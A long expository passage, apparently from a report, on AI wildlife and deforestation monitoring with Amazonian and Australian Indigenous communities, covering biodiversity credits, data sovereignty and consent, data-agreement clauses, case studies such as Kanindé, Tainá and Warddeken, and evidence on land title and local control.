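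Under the 2024 terms in Savimbo's *Our projects*, the landholder receives half the revenue from a credit within 60 days of its sale. Savimbo also provides equipment and pays local monitors a monthly salary regardless of sales. Landholders who complete a successful year on a biodiversity or carbon contract share 7% of the company's equity.

In 2023, Savimbo was offering credits in advance for $5 each. If credits cannot overlap, a hectare can earn about six a year. At that price they would bring in $30, of which the landholder would get $15. A family with 50 hectares would earn $750 a year if jaguars appeared often enough for every hectare to earn all its possible credits and every credit sold.

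Cercarbono, a Colombian certifier, provides the outside check on Savimbo and issues the credits. It gave Savimbo's method final approval in August 2024, after a public consultation that began in December 2023, according to Carbon Pulse's *Cercarbono approves first biodiversity credit methodology* (2024). The outside check is important because Savimbo wrote the method, validates the videos and keeps half the revenue, so it would gain from approving a doubtful sighting. A certifier that charged a fee per credit would also gain from issuing more.

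A year later, Cercarbono was about to issue its first biodiversity credits, to a Colombian project with a US-based developer, according to Carbon Pulse's *Cercarbono is set to issue first ever biodiversity credits to Colombian project* (2025). The description fits Savimbo. The developer planned to list the credits on an international trading platform, but issued credits may not sell. Savimbo's project page explains how it divides revenue but doesn't give the amount, so it is unclear how much its roughly 200 farmers and 13 Indigenous groups receive.

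### Weak demand and the cost of checking

In late 2023, Savimbo's projects covered about 16,500 hectares. If every hectare earned six credits a year, the company would need buyers for 99,000 credits annually. Zynobia Newman and colleagues cite reports that the most developed schemes together covered more than 800,000 hectares and had $8 million in financial commitments, about $10 per hectare. They doubt whether demand would be steady enough without offsets, which let a company use credits to compensate for damage it causes elsewhere.

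Mongabay's *Colombia voluntary biodiversity credit methodology is first to be approved* (2024) reports that, according to Cercarbono, Savimbo's credits "can never be used to provide offsets of any kind". A mining company therefore cannot use credits for jaguars in Putumayo to offset damage from a mine elsewhere, but the ban also removes the strongest reason to buy. A company that buys credits for its reputation, rather than to get a permit, can stop when profits fall. The CBD Alliance objects to credits in general, saying that they create "permissions to destroy". The ban on offsets largely answers this objection, as long as someone checks what buyers claim.

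Supporters expect demand to grow as governments require companies to disclose their effects on nature. Public buyers could also fill the gap in demand. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has a $4 million Jaguar Impact Initiative that pays for conservation results in the jaguar's range, with $3 million of the money coming from the French government. The $4 million is half of all the commitments in the 2023 count. Governments already provide 83% of the world's nature finance, according to WRI's *Biodiversity credits explained*, so a public buyer would not be unusual. However, communities would again depend on government budgets.

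Checking the results is expensive where roads are poor. The hypothetical 20-camera networks described earlier would cost $7,000 a year at an easily reached site and about $26,000 at a remote one. For its half of the revenue to cover these costs, Savimbo would have to sell every possible credit from about 470 hectares at the first site or 1,750 at the second, and nothing would be left for certification or its other staff. The forests with the most wildlife may well earn the least from it because they are remote.

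Savimbo keeps the measurement simple by using one animal that anyone can recognise on video. Its method is open-source, so other groups can adopt it without designing their own. Relying on a single species makes the credits cheaper to check, but the buyer learns less about the forest.

### Paying for what a camera can count

A jaguar can range over thousands of hectares, so one animal might generate credits on several farms and then not appear on any of their cameras for months. Two neighbours who protect their forest equally well could earn different amounts because of where the animal hunts. A community whose forest has rare frogs and no jaguars would earn nothing from a jaguar credit. If software missed the only jaguar video in a two-month period, the landholder would lose $2.50 for each hectare the sighting would have covered.

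The payment gives a farmer who might otherwise shoot a jaguar for killing a calf a financial reason to leave it alone. However, 50 hectares credited for two months would bring in $125, which may be less than the calf was worth.

Developers can make income depend less on sightings. Savimbo's monitors earn a salary regardless of what the cameras record, much like the paid patrols in Peru. A community can also document more than one species. Mongabay's *In Panama’s Darién forest, Indigenous communities test a new way to fund* (2026) reports that four Wounaan and Emberá-Wounaan villages recorded more than 200 species across 18,000 hectares threatened by illegal logging and farming. A funder who paid for the whole record would have less reason to favour the jaguar, but the villagers would have more to document.

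Forest Trends' *Valuing the Priceless* describes the Biodiversity Stewardship Units of the Yawanawá, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, whose association designed them with the company Wildlife Works. The method takes account of language, tradition and spiritual values as well as wildlife, so it recognises work that cameras cannot detect. It also raises the awkward question of who would check whether a tradition was in good health. A community might reasonably prefer to have outsiders monitor its wildlife than assess its traditions.

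### Who signs for the community

Someone has to sign the contract and receive the money, and Colombia's older carbon market shows that this can divide communities. *Proyecto de bonos de carbono dividió a indígenas en Guainía* (Giraldo Zuluaga, 2026) reports that a carbon project run by the organisation Masbosques divided Indigenous people in Guainía, in eastern Colombia. It is the second Masbosques carbon project in two years to reach the Constitutional Court, which was preparing its ruling in November.

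The journalist Andrés Bermúdez Liévano investigated another carbon project, on the Monochoa reservation in the Colombian Amazon. The project's documents list two communities and a settlement on the reservation, and name four companies and two local Indigenous leaders among the proponents. A buyer could not tell from two leaders' names whether everyone on the reservation had agreed. The project sold its first credits five days after registration, which would have left a resident who objected little time to stop the sale.

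Biodiversity credits carry the same risk, but Savimbo's contracts last one year, while many carbon contracts last 30. Ñawi K. Flores, a Kichwa leader who has taken part in private meetings with Savimbo, told Mongabay that this lets Indigenous people try the scheme once and then decline to continue. A short contract limits the damage if the wrong person signs, but it does not settle who should sign, and it also lets the company leave after a year.

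The ETH BiodivX team has tried to give Indigenous people control of this decision. The team adapted AI, sound recorders and drones for Amazonian communities and won a $250,000 bonus prize in XPRIZE Rainforest, a competition for technology to survey rainforest life. It used the prize to set up the IPLC Science Fund, announced at the COP30 climate summit in Belém. According to Clark University's *ETH BiodivX team launches groundbreaking Indigenous-led conservation fund at COP 30*, scientists and communities design projects together, and an Indigenous Data Council approves or rejects them. Every funding decision needs the consensus of the Indigenous and local representatives, so any one of them can block it. Five advisers from Indigenous and local communities also review the board's decisions.

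This fund supports projects that communities choose, so their income does not depend on how many animals a camera detects. Gabriel Nunes, its co-chair, says that ordinary grants make communities compete with global universities and then accept the funder's priorities. The fund's weakness is that it is small. It is an endowment, so it invests its capital and spends the returns. If it spent 4% a year, it would have $10,000 for the whole Amazon, not quite enough to equip one easily reached camera network.

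The veto protects communities from outsiders' projects, but it also lets one representative stop a project that every other community wants. The rules require that peers recognise each representative as a leader, with third-party testimonials as evidence. This should exclude someone a company has simply appointed, but it would help less in a place like Guainía if rival leaders each had supporters willing to vouch for them.

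## Consent, participation and control over data

A developer can accurately say that a community took part in an AI project even if residents only carried cameras into the forest. Participation protects people better when they can also refuse the project, decide who sees the data, and take the data back. These powers are part of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. In a Mongabay commentary, McKalee Steen, a researcher and citizen of the Cherokee Nation, and data scientist Magali de Bruyn say that Indigenous ownership and management of data must also guide AI development.

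### Degrees of participation

| What people do | Example | What they may still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hear about the project | Most researchers in the 2017 camera-trap survey told residents about their cameras | Refuse the cameras |
| Collect data | Residents install and move cameras for Project Guacamaya | Set the project's priorities |
| Label data | Volunteers identify wildlife on iNaturalist | Decide what developers do with the labels |
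| Choose the question | Indigenous groups in Australia design monitoring under the Eyes on Country programme | Change the software or replace the funder |
| Hold a veto | Community representatives can block any grant from the IPLC Science Fund | Pay for a project the fund cannot afford |
| Own the system | An Indigenous neighbourhood in Manaus keeps the computer that holds its wildlife records | Run it without outside software and networks |

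A community can have one of these powers without the others. SBS's *Rangers make finding platypus their ngunba one priority* describes how 11 Indigenous groups are designing their own monitoring under Eyes on Country, a programme that the conservation charity WWF-Australia set up with money from Google's charitable arm. One search was for the platypus, or *ngunba*, which Dennis Hunter of Djabugay Aboriginal Corporations had not seen for 30 years. The groups can choose which animals to look for, but they sort their pictures with Wildlife Insights, which uses Google's AI, and Google can change the software.

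Local people can change what developers build by helping to choose the question. Rangers in northern Australia protect turtle nests from feral pigs, and analysts used to spend hours searching aerial photographs for nests and pig tracks. NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Using artificial intelligence to protect baby turtles from feral pigs* reports that the rangers asked for results in time to make decisions on the beach. Developers then built a tool that starts analysing the pictures as soon as someone uploads them. Residents can also help with design from the start. In *Charting the Course*, Longdon describes taking sound sensors to a community beside Ghana's Bosomtwe Range Forest Reserve, where residents helped with both the monitoring and the design.

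Plans for local ownership of data need to specify who the owner will be. Under Amazon.ia's plan, Amazonian institutions would own the data systems, but an institute in a capital city could own recordings from a village that has no say over them.

Consultation can also be a formality. *The scope of empowerment for conservation and communities* (Petriello, Redmore and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 121 highly cited conservation papers that claimed or assessed empowerment. Only 30% defined the term, and the data came largely from men or from people who were not Indigenous. The review also cites earlier research in which participation alone rarely redistributed power and sometimes reinforced existing imbalances. If organisers cannot name anything they changed after a consultation, such as a camera they moved, a species they added or a use of the data they dropped, it probably had little influence.

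### Consent as a continuing process

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the right of Indigenous Peoples to accept or refuse a project that affects them. Consent is free only if people are able to refuse and no one threatens or bribes them. It is prior if the discussion happens before a grant application has fixed the sites, species and budget. To be informed, people need to know who will see the data, what a model could learn from it, and what could go wrong.

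A single consent agreement cannot cover a whole AI project, because the uses of the data change. Suppose a community agrees to let an institute count tapirs with camera traps. Later, the institute wants to train a model on the pictures, the police ask for photographs of loggers, and a company offers to buy biodiversity credits. The original agreement covers none of these, so the institute should ask for consent again each time. It should also ask at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed, because people may feel differently about the cameras after living with them for a year.

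Explaining AI clearly enough for people to make an informed decision takes some effort. In *What we learned by listening*, Hamzah, Rivera and colleagues describe one approach, used at a workshop in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon. Participants trained a simple image classifier on their own selfies, then discussed what happens when the training examples are skewed. A session like this shows people why a developer wants their pictures, but they also need to see the contract to learn what a particular company will do with the pictures.

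A ten-member council that met for half a day each month would take up 60 working days a year. If a day's work were worth $20, that time would be worth $1,200, the price of three of the camera traps used in Rondônia. If an institute does not pay for this time, the community subsidises the project, and people who cannot afford to miss work will stay away. Paying members the same amount whether they approve or reject a proposal would avoid buying their consent.

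### FAIR, CARE and the location of a rare species

The FAIR principles are rules for making data useful to other people and their software. Data should be findable in a catalogue, accessible through a standard procedure, interoperable (in formats that work with other datasets) and reusable under a clear licence. The CARE principles, which signatories of the Mamirauá Declaration have promised to follow, are rules for Indigenous data. An Indigenous community should benefit collectively from its data and have authority to control it. People who use the data have a responsibility to show how they support the community and an ethical duty to put its rights and wellbeing first.

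The two sets of rules can conflict when a camera on Indigenous land photographs the nest of a threatened macaw. Under FAIR, the most useful record would include exact coordinates in a standard format. Modellers could use them to improve the species' range map, and a regulator could check for the nest before approving a mine. Under CARE, the community decides whether anyone else should know about the nest, and it may refuse because a wildlife trafficker could use the same coordinates.

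FAIR does not require open access, so a compromise is often possible. A database could show that a record exists and whom to ask for the details. It could also give only the 10-kilometre square that contains the nest, which would leave a trafficker 100 square kilometres to search, though this would hide little if the square had only one patch of forest. The community could still give the exact location to the environmental agency in confidence. If even the news that macaws nest in the territory would attract trappers, the community can use its authority under CARE to keep the record out of the catalogue altogether.

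Participants in the Manaus workshop made a similar distinction. They wanted most of their observations to be public, along with local plant names, medicinal uses and food traditions. But they wanted to keep observations of rare species private, and to protect species with spiritual or historical meaning from outsiders who might exploit them.

Withholding records hinders science. Hamzah and colleagues note that only 1.12% of the records in GBIF, the global biodiversity database, come from Brazil, which has nearly 6% of the world's land. If Indigenous communities kept all their records private, models would continue to perform badly in their forests. But much of the data needed to train a model is not sensitive. Developers can train a bird-sound model on a birdsong without knowing where it was recorded, and records of common species need little secrecy. Withholding locations does more harm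 to range maps, which depend on coordinates.

Some people object to treating knowledge as data at all. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, told Mongabay (2026) that Indigenous knowledge is not data to be harvested. Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand expert on Indigenous data sovereignty, raised a related objection in response to a paper that applied Navajo and Māori values to AI. Taiuru calls it digital colonialism when non-Indigenous engineers and developers write Indigenous values into academic frameworks (Mongabay, *How can Indigenous knowledge reshape AI development?*, 2026). On this view, a company cannot satisfy CARE by drafting respectful principles itself, because the community would still lack the authority to decide.

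### A data agreement, clause by clause

A written agreement can settle many of these questions before anyone installs a camera. Its purpose clause should be narrow enough for residents to check whether it is being followed, such as "to estimate tapir numbers in this forest from 2027 to 2029." A clause like "for research and conservation" could cover almost any use of the data, including police patrols.

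The storage clause states where the photographs are kept and who holds copies. Wildlife Insights stores photographs online, which lets users open them from any device but puts a copy outside the community. *wildtag.ai* (Cowans, 2026) presents a free desktop program that detects and classifies animals offline, so the photographs can stay on the user's computer. A computer in a humid village can break or be stolen, so the community also needs an encrypted backup and an agreement on who holds the key.

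The access clause should distinguish between raw pictures and summaries, because a biologist may need every picture of a tapir while a ministry may need only the yearly count. The clause should also name the person or council that decides on requests, set a deadline for answers, and require a log of who opened which files, with a separate rule for requests from the police.

Restricting access to data makes public oversight harder. A government that pays for forest protection, or a company that buys a credit, needs more than a community's word that the animals are there. An independent auditor could inspect the raw data in confidence and publish only the conclusion, which would keep details such as nest locations private. The government or company would have to trust the auditor.

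Agreements often need to treat model training separately from model use. A developer can run an existing model on a community's pictures to sort them, then delete everything. Training changes the model, and that change remains after the developer deletes the pictures. A community can therefore allow sorting but refuse training. It could also require the developer to train the model on a computer in the village so that the pictures never leave, but the developer would still take away a model trained on them.

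The commercial clause should cover the data, any model trained on them, and any credits or services sold using either. If the clause mentions only the pictures, a company could argue that it is free to sell the model. The *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) of Warddeken Land Management, an Indigenous organisation in northern Australia, states that the Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in the report belongs exclusively to the Nawarddeken people and that nobody may reproduce it without their consent. An AI agreement could extend similar wording to trained models and set out how the parties will divide any income.

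A withdrawal clause sets out who can end the agreement, how much notice they must give, and when the institute must delete its copies and backups. It cannot recall pictures the institute has already published, so publication needs a separate decision.

The hardest clause to write covers what happens to a trained model after consent ends. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the withdrawn pictures, but this can be expensive. A developer can prepare for withdrawals by dividing the training data among ten smaller models and combining their predictions by vote. If all of a community's pictures were used to train one of these models, the developer has to retrain only that model when the community withdraws. However, each model learns from fewer examples, so the combined system may be less accurate. Faster methods adjust the finished model to weaken the influence of particular pictures,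 but proving that no influence remains is difficult.

None of these methods affects copies that other people have already downloaded, and many people have downloaded the software behind Guacamaya's camera-trap model. A realistic agreement might require the developer to stop distributing the old model and leave the pictures out of all future versions. Stricter terms make sense where a model could reveal sensitive information. For example, people could still use a range map based on withdrawn coordinates to find a nest, while a classifier trained to recognize tapirs would reveal little about any one forest.

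### Kanindé's system in Rondônia

The monitoring scheme led by the Kanindé association in Rondônia gives Indigenous leaders control over its results. Four Indigenous associations manage the scheme jointly with Kanindé, and communities helped define its monitoring methods and safeguards from the beginning. Kanindé developed the software with SOLVED, a mapping company.

The system uses machine learning on Google Earth Engine to look for forest damage in optical and radar satellite images. Analysts compare the alerts with sharper images, and monitors check some of them on the ground. The software adds records of environmental fines and rural property claims, which the communities had identified as important for legal action. Automated reports go to Indigenous leaders, who decide whether anyone else, including the authorities, may see them.

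Comini reports that the alerts have led to joint operations with officials that resulted in equipment seizures and arrests. Leaders can evidently control the data and still cooperate with the state. Comini does not give the number of arrests or compare forest loss with that in similar territories, so the case does not show how much forest the system saved. Comini also consulted Kanindé and its main partner, WWF-Brazil, which both have an interest in making the scheme look good.

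A leader who controls reports could hide damage. One who had made a private deal with outsiders, as some residents had in the Peruvian trial, might not pass on an alert. In Rondônia this risk is limited because the satellite images are public, so INPE or a journalist could find the same clearing. The leaders control only the evidence from the ground, such as drone footage and the names of witnesses, which is also the most dangerous material to leak.

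Their control also has technical limits. The scheme sorts its camera-trap pictures with Wildlife Insights, which puts copies online, and its satellite analysis depends on Google Earth Engine. INPE had to close one of its own alert systems because it also depended on Earth Engine. Comini adds that expanding the scheme would require government bodies to recognise Indigenous monitoring formally. Until they do, agencies can ignore the reports that leaders choose to send.

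### Tainá in Manaus

Tainá is an AI assistant from the conservation technology group GainForest, which began developing it alongside the ETH BiodivX team. A user sends it a photograph, text or sound through the messaging app Telegram, and it helps identify the species and saves a record. Each community keeps its own copy on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, which connects to the internet through Starlink satellites. A local "champion" manages access, and a data council decides what to share.

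GainForest tested the second version at Parque das Tribos, an urban neighbourhood of Manaus where families from several Indigenous peoples live. About 30 people, most of them young, attended a two-day workshop. Participants then logged 160 observations in a three-day survey scheduled after school. The team left behind the computer, the satellite connection, phones and three sound recorders.

During the test, some participants hesitated or could not join because Telegram charged new users in Brazil R$7, a little over $1, to verify their accounts by text message. The team lent them phones with the app already installed. Tainá also handled voice messages in local dialects poorly, including those from participants who spoke Portuguese. This undermines one of the main reasons to use a voice assistant, which is to include people who find writing difficult. Participants liked being able to correct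 Tainá's mistakes, but they could not yet edit an observation after uploading it.

Hamzah and colleagues say that the data are stored on the community's device, not on GainForest's servers. This gives the community more control than a normal cloud service would, but the photographs still pass through Telegram, which keeps ordinary chats on its servers. The council could therefore keep its record of a rare orchid private while a copy of the photograph remained in someone's chat history. A data agreement for Tainá would need to cover Telegram as well as the device.

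The account comes from the people who ran the pilot, including the two local champions, and covers only five days of activity. It is good evidence of the practical problems because the team had no reason to exaggerate them. It cannot show whether the council will still be meeting in two years, who will pay for the satellite connection, or whether the records will influence decisions about land or wildlife. GainForest hopes communities can use their observations in certificates that attract funding, but the pilot did not test whether anyone would pay.

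### Rangers in Warddeken and Kakadu

Indigenous rangers have worked with AI for longer in Australia, though with far more public money and research support than most Amazonian communities have. An early example is Healthy Country AI in Kakadu National Park, in the Northern Territory. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Culturally responsible AI to care for biodiversity and values on Country* (2021) describes how CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed it with rangers and Bininj Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people with customary rights to the land. The system helps them manage invasive weeds that damage wildlife and cultural practices. According to Channelwise's *Science Indigenous knowledge and AI weave environmental magic*, the Traditional Owners control the drones that collect its images, and rangers receive the results in near real time.

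The *Mayh* (animal) programme in the neighbouring Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area began in 2017. Karrkad Kanjdji Trust's *Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area* explains that the Nawarddeken Traditional Owners requested it to help small mammals recover. Rangers combine pictures from up to 60 camera sites with their own knowledge to decide, for example, where and when to burn vegetation. The community had therefore chosen its aim and was running the programme before AI was introduced.

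In 2026, Warddeken Land Management, Charles Darwin University and CSIRO published a study of what happened when the programme adopted MegaDetector, after long consultation about safeguards. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Before | With MegaDetector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for people to analyse | 925,088 | 172,290 | −81% |
| Time to process a survey | 6 months | 2 months | −67% |
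| Average processing time per fortnight | 52.6 hours | 41.8 hours | −21% |

Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026) reports an 81.4% cut in the image-processing workload, but that figure measures the fall in the number of images. The rangers' hours per fortnight fell by only about a fifth. If they kept up those hours for the full six months before AI and the full two months with it, the total time for a survey fell by nearly three-quarters.

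The rangers used the time to identify species, record their own language, make videos and newsletters, and run workshops. Cara Penton, an ecologist who works for both Warddeken and the university, said the priority was to protect local voices, knowledge and jobs. The rangers had other work to move on to, unlike an assistant hired only to sort pictures.

People still check the images that MegaDetector passes on. Penton calls the result "strong data", meaning that local people have helped to collect, verify and process it. However, the software set aside 752,798 images, and any small mammals in them could go unnoticed. Checking a random 1% of these images would take about 21 hours at ten seconds each. If that check found eight missed animals, the full set would probably contain about 800 missed animals.

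The before-and-after figures are good evidence of saved time, since little else could have removed 750,000 images from the queue. They do not show that small mammals became more common or that rangers made better decisions about burning. They also do not show what local control contributed, because there was no comparison with a programme run by outsiders using the same software.

### Does local control improve results?

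The broadest evidence comes from conservation projects in general, few of which would have used AI. *Reviewing the science on 50 years of conservation* (Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues, 2024) analysed 662 English-language studies, each about one site where a conservation effort began between 1970 and 2019 or followed much older local customs. It recorded whether communities had no involvement in decisions, some involvement or the most influence, and classified the reported results for nature and for people as negative, mixed or positive.

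The table converts their regression results into odds ratios for a better result, compared with projects that had no community involvement.

| Community influence | Results for nature (182 studies) | Results for people (294 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Some involvement | 1.7 (95% interval 0.7 to 4.4) | 2.9 (1.5 to 5.5) |
| Locally led | 9.5 (2.6 to 34) | 13.3 (5.0 to 35) |

An odds ratio of 9.5 is a large effect. If projects without community involvement had a 30% chance of a positive result for nature, locally led ones would have about an 80% chance. Partial community involvement had no clear link with results for nature, which supports the criticism of token consultation. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

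These are correlations, and local control may not explain all of the difference. Communities may find it easier to keep control of remote forests that few companies want, and those forests would probably be in better condition anyway. A well-organised community may also be good at both winning control and protecting wildlife. The sample includes 64 cases of customary management that had lasted for generations. Institutions that failed long ago would not appear among them, so these cases may make local control look more reliable than it is.

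The measurements have weaknesses too. Dawson and colleagues relied on each study's description of the decision-making, and a single researcher coded most of the information from each study. In 42% of the studies with ecological results, the evidence consisted of people's perceptions or of human activities such as logging, with no direct biological measurements.

Conflicts of interest also affected the reported results. In 94 of the 662 studies, the authors or funders were connected to the project being assessed. Among studies that reported on both nature and people, 65% of those with a conflict found positive results for both, compared with 30% of the others. When Dawson and colleagues removed the studies with conflicts, the link between local leadership and good results became slightly stronger. In the remaining studies, none of the projects without community involvement had positive results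 for both, compared with 19% of those with some involvement and 59% of those that were locally led. The same caution applies to AI projects, since developers or partners wrote much of the available information about Tainá, Kanindé and Warddeken.

A more recent analysis, *Insights from equitable governance assessments in conservation areas around the world* (Dehmel, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2025), compared 37 protected and conserved areas in 19 countries and found a weaker pattern. At each one, groups such as managers, community leaders and ordinary residents met separately and scored how fairly the area was run, from 0 to 3 on up to ten principles. The groups then discussed their answers together.

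Areas run by or with communities scored slightly higher than those run by governments alone. But community-run areas had a statistically significant advantage on only one principle, access to justice. Areas where communities and governments shared control did significantly better on three: reducing harm to residents, sharing benefits and achieving their objectives. Dehmel and colleagues suggest that the differences may be modest because the samples were small and because a government can still dominate an area that is officially under community control.

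Dawson and colleagues looked at reported results for people and nature, while Dehmel's team looked at whether participants thought the governance was fair. The 37 areas are not typical and probably exclude the worst-run ones. Organisers use this type of assessment only where there is no open conflict and managers are willing to address problems, and 17 other completed assessments are missing because the organisers did not reply, did not send the data or considered them too sensitive.

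Neither analysis tests AI, but together they make it plausible that a camera network will work better if residents have real authority over it. A direct test would compare similar communities using the same cameras and software, some under local control and others under outside control.

### Who speaks for the community

In practice, giving control to "the community" means giving it to particular people. In Dehmel and colleagues' analysis, community leaders rated the fairness of their areas significantly higher than ordinary members did, and were also more positive about how fairly benefits were shared. At sites in Bolivia and Kenya, residents complained that leaders had kept jobs, information or other benefits for themselves.

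Leaders may not notice which groups are left out of decisions. At sites in Kenya and Zambia, only the women's and youth groups pointed out that women and young people had little part in decisions. Across all the sites, young people gave lower scores than men for participation and lower scores than both men and women for benefit-sharing. They were more positive than men about respect for rights, so their complaints were specific to participation and benefit-sharing.

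AI projects can strengthen or weaken existing authority within a community. A leader who controls the password to a camera network gains new power over neighbours. Training young people to use the software can weaken the authority of elders. The participants in the Manaus workshop, most of them young, discussed which culturally important species to hide from outsiders, and elders might have chosen different ones. At Warddeken, the senior ranger Suzanna Nabulwad said it was important to talk to elders about using technology the right way on their land.

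The separate meetings in Dehmel and colleagues' assessments could be a useful model for data agreements. Women, young people, elders and leaders could discuss a proposal in separate groups before meeting together, so that nobody has to contradict a leader or a husband in public. The organisers could then record each group's objections instead of a single community answer. This would take more time and therefore increase payments to participants.

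Reserving seats for women on a data council would help, but the other members could still outvote them. A stronger rule would give a group the final say over data that mainly affect it. Women who gather firewood could then veto cameras on the paths they use, for example.

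## Land rights, state capacity and law

A village council can keep a wildlife camera off a path, but only the state can cancel a mining concession or arrest a logger. The same alert from an AI monitoring system can therefore lead to police action in one territory and have no effect in another, depending on who legally holds the land, whether officials act on the information, and whether anyone dares to report what they have seen.

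### Collective land title

In Brazil, an Indigenous people gains full rights to its territory in stages, ending with a presidential decree called homologation. After that, outsiders have few ways to contest the boundaries, and residents have exclusive use of the soil and rivers. They can also call on federal agencies to monitor and enforce the border, according to UC San Diego's *Indigenous Property Rights Protect the Amazon Rainforest*.

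Comini reports that Indigenous territories and protected areas hold more than half of the Amazon's forest but accounted for only 13% of the clearing between 2000 and 2018. Legal protection may not explain the difference, because many of these areas are too remote to attract ranchers. Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, reduced this problem by comparing land just inside and just outside territory borders, before and after the homologation decree. Both sides usually have similar soil, rainfall and roads, so the decree probably caused any gap in deforestation that opened only afterward.

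The researchers' own summary, the Hoover Institution's *Stronger Property Rights Slow Deforestation in the Amazon*, gives the results for 1982 to 2016:

| Status of the territory | Change in deforestation near the border |
|---|---|
| Homologated, first five years | Down 2 percentage points, from a baseline of 3% |
| Declared but not yet homologated | Down 0.2 points |
| Never homologated | No change |

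If loggers moved across the border, clearing would fall inside the territory and rise outside it, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect. But Comini, citing the same study, says territories also reduce clearing for about 10 kilometres beyond their borders. If so, the comparison would understate the effect. The result would also be misleading if presidents had signed decrees first for the territories with the least clearing. *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde, 2023) found no significant link between earlier clearing and the timing of the decree. It also found that more forest grew back on cleared land after homologation.

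Results from other tests are less uniform. In Peru, Blackman, Corral and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Titling indigenous communities protects forests in the Peruvian Amazon* that title cut clearing by more than three-quarters, but only in the year of the award and the year after. In *Impacts of the Homologation of Indigenous Lands on Mitigating Deforestation*, Godoy, Macedo and Luz (2026) followed 22 Brazilian territories. Clearing fell after homologation in 14, rose in five, and appeared for the first time in three. If each territory had an even chance of improving, 14 or more would improve about 14% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that homologation reduces clearing.

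*Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* found that Indigenous and other public reserves in the Amazon reduced clearing less than quilombola land did, which Afro-descendant communities own collectively. In Colombia, *Land tenure security and forest cover in the Colombian Amazon* (2024) describes secure tenure's effect on forests as mixed, partly because other causes of clearing alter that effect. Land title probably reduces deforestation in Brazil and Peru, but the two-thirds figure should not be applied to every territory.

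Governments grant titles slowly and unevenly. Godoy and colleagues count 139 territories in the Legal Amazon homologated by Brazilian presidents from 1995 to 2002, none from 2019 to 2022, and 20 from 2023 to 2025. Only 176 of more than 5,900 quilombola territories have title, according to *The impact of land tenure on deforestation and reforestation in Quilombola territories*. In Peru, Rainforest Foundation US's *Securing the Amazon* reports that fewer than half of 1,209 targeted communities completed the titling process, despite more than $158 million of investment. That is over $260,000 per completed title, although some of the money went to unfinished cases. The most expensive community monitoring kit in Acre costs $15,000 and can arrive within months, so donors may find it easier to fund than titling.

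A community without legal title to its land benefits less from monitoring tools. Software can flag a clearing as an invasion of Indigenous land only if someone has entered the boundary, and an official may not accept a boundary that the state has never recognised. This is an inference from how the tools work, because none of the studies of land titling tested whether alerts save more forest on titled land.

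Land law can also reward the people deforestation alerts are meant to catch. *Legal incentives for public land grabbing via deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Brito and Almeida, 2026) describes how land grabbers invade public forest, clear it to signal occupation, and then ask the government for title. A dated satellite image of the clearing could support their claim. On private land, clear boundaries seem to help protect forest. Virginia Tech's *Researchers find secure land rights protect the rainforest* (2025) describes a study of more than 35,000 rural properties in Acre, where owners with undisputed boundaries cleared less than those with overlapping claims.

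### Whether officials act on what they know

Brazil offers something close to a natural experiment because its satellite monitoring continued while its governments changed. Using official satellite data, *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure* found that clearing inside Indigenous territories was 195% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2018 and reached 30% further in from the borders.

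President Jair Bolsonaro's government had these maps, but in August 2019 it dismissed the director of INPE, Brazil's space research institute, after he defended the institute's deforestation figures. *Investigating the Yanomami malaria outbreak puzzle* reports that Bolsonaro also moved responsibility for demarcating Indigenous land to the agriculture ministry that year, and it links a surge in illegal mining under his government to a peak in malaria among the Yanomami people. *Brazil's Yanomami health disaster* describes the deaths of hundreds of Yanomami children. Detecting clearings more accurately would have done little to help the Yanomami without a government willing to remove the miners.

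Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021 to about 5,800 in 2025, according to INPE. The government that took office in 2023 resumed demarcation and has removed outsiders from 12 Indigenous territories. Policy may not explain the whole fall, because cattle prices and weather also changed. The basic monitoring system, however, was much the same when clearing was high and when it was low.

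A willing government may still lack staff, and Brazil is short of environmental agents. Suppose an agency can inspect 200 sites a year, and a new model raises the number of alerts from 250 to 2,500. The share of alerts it can inspect would fall from 80% to 8%. The agency still gains if the model helps it choose the 200 worst cases. But if the model ranks cases by area, a small land invasion beside a village will never reach the top of the list.

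Political support can also disappear after an election. Díaz Páez (2026) reports in *Consulta previa y cambio climático* that Colombia's new government is moving to change prior consultation with Indigenous and local communities. Interviewed by Barros (2026) for *Extrema-direita vê indígenas como 'descartáveis', diz líder do Cimi*, Luís Ventura of Cimi, a Brazilian Indigenous rights body linked to the Catholic Church, criticised President Lula for slow demarcation of Indigenous lands and warned of the risks of a government led by Flávio Bolsonaro. A monitoring scheme that can reach the police only through one supportive ministry is vulnerable to both government delay and a change of government.

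### The danger of reporting a crime

The campaign group Global Witness documented 124 killings of land and environmental defenders in 2025, of which 105 were in Latin America. Grattan (2026), in *Latin America accounted for 85% of environmental defender killings in 2025*, gives the changes by country:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 48 | 39 |
| Brazil | 12 | 26 |
| Honduras | 6 | 12 |
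| Mexico | 19 | 10 |
| World | 142 | 124 |

Of the 2025 killings, 84 were linked to land disputes and more than a third to organised crime or hired killers. Seven of the dead were members of Indigenous guards, the community groups that patrol territories. Half of the Brazilian killings were in Pará and Rondônia, the latter being the state where the Kanindé association's monitors work.

The figures count only known killings, and Global Witness warns that many others go unreported. The number of defenders is unknown, so the figures cannot be used to calculate an individual defender's risk. They also do not show how many victims were responding to an alert. The Peruvian trial of alerts and paid patrols offers little guidance on the most dangerous places, because safety was one of the criteria for choosing its communities.

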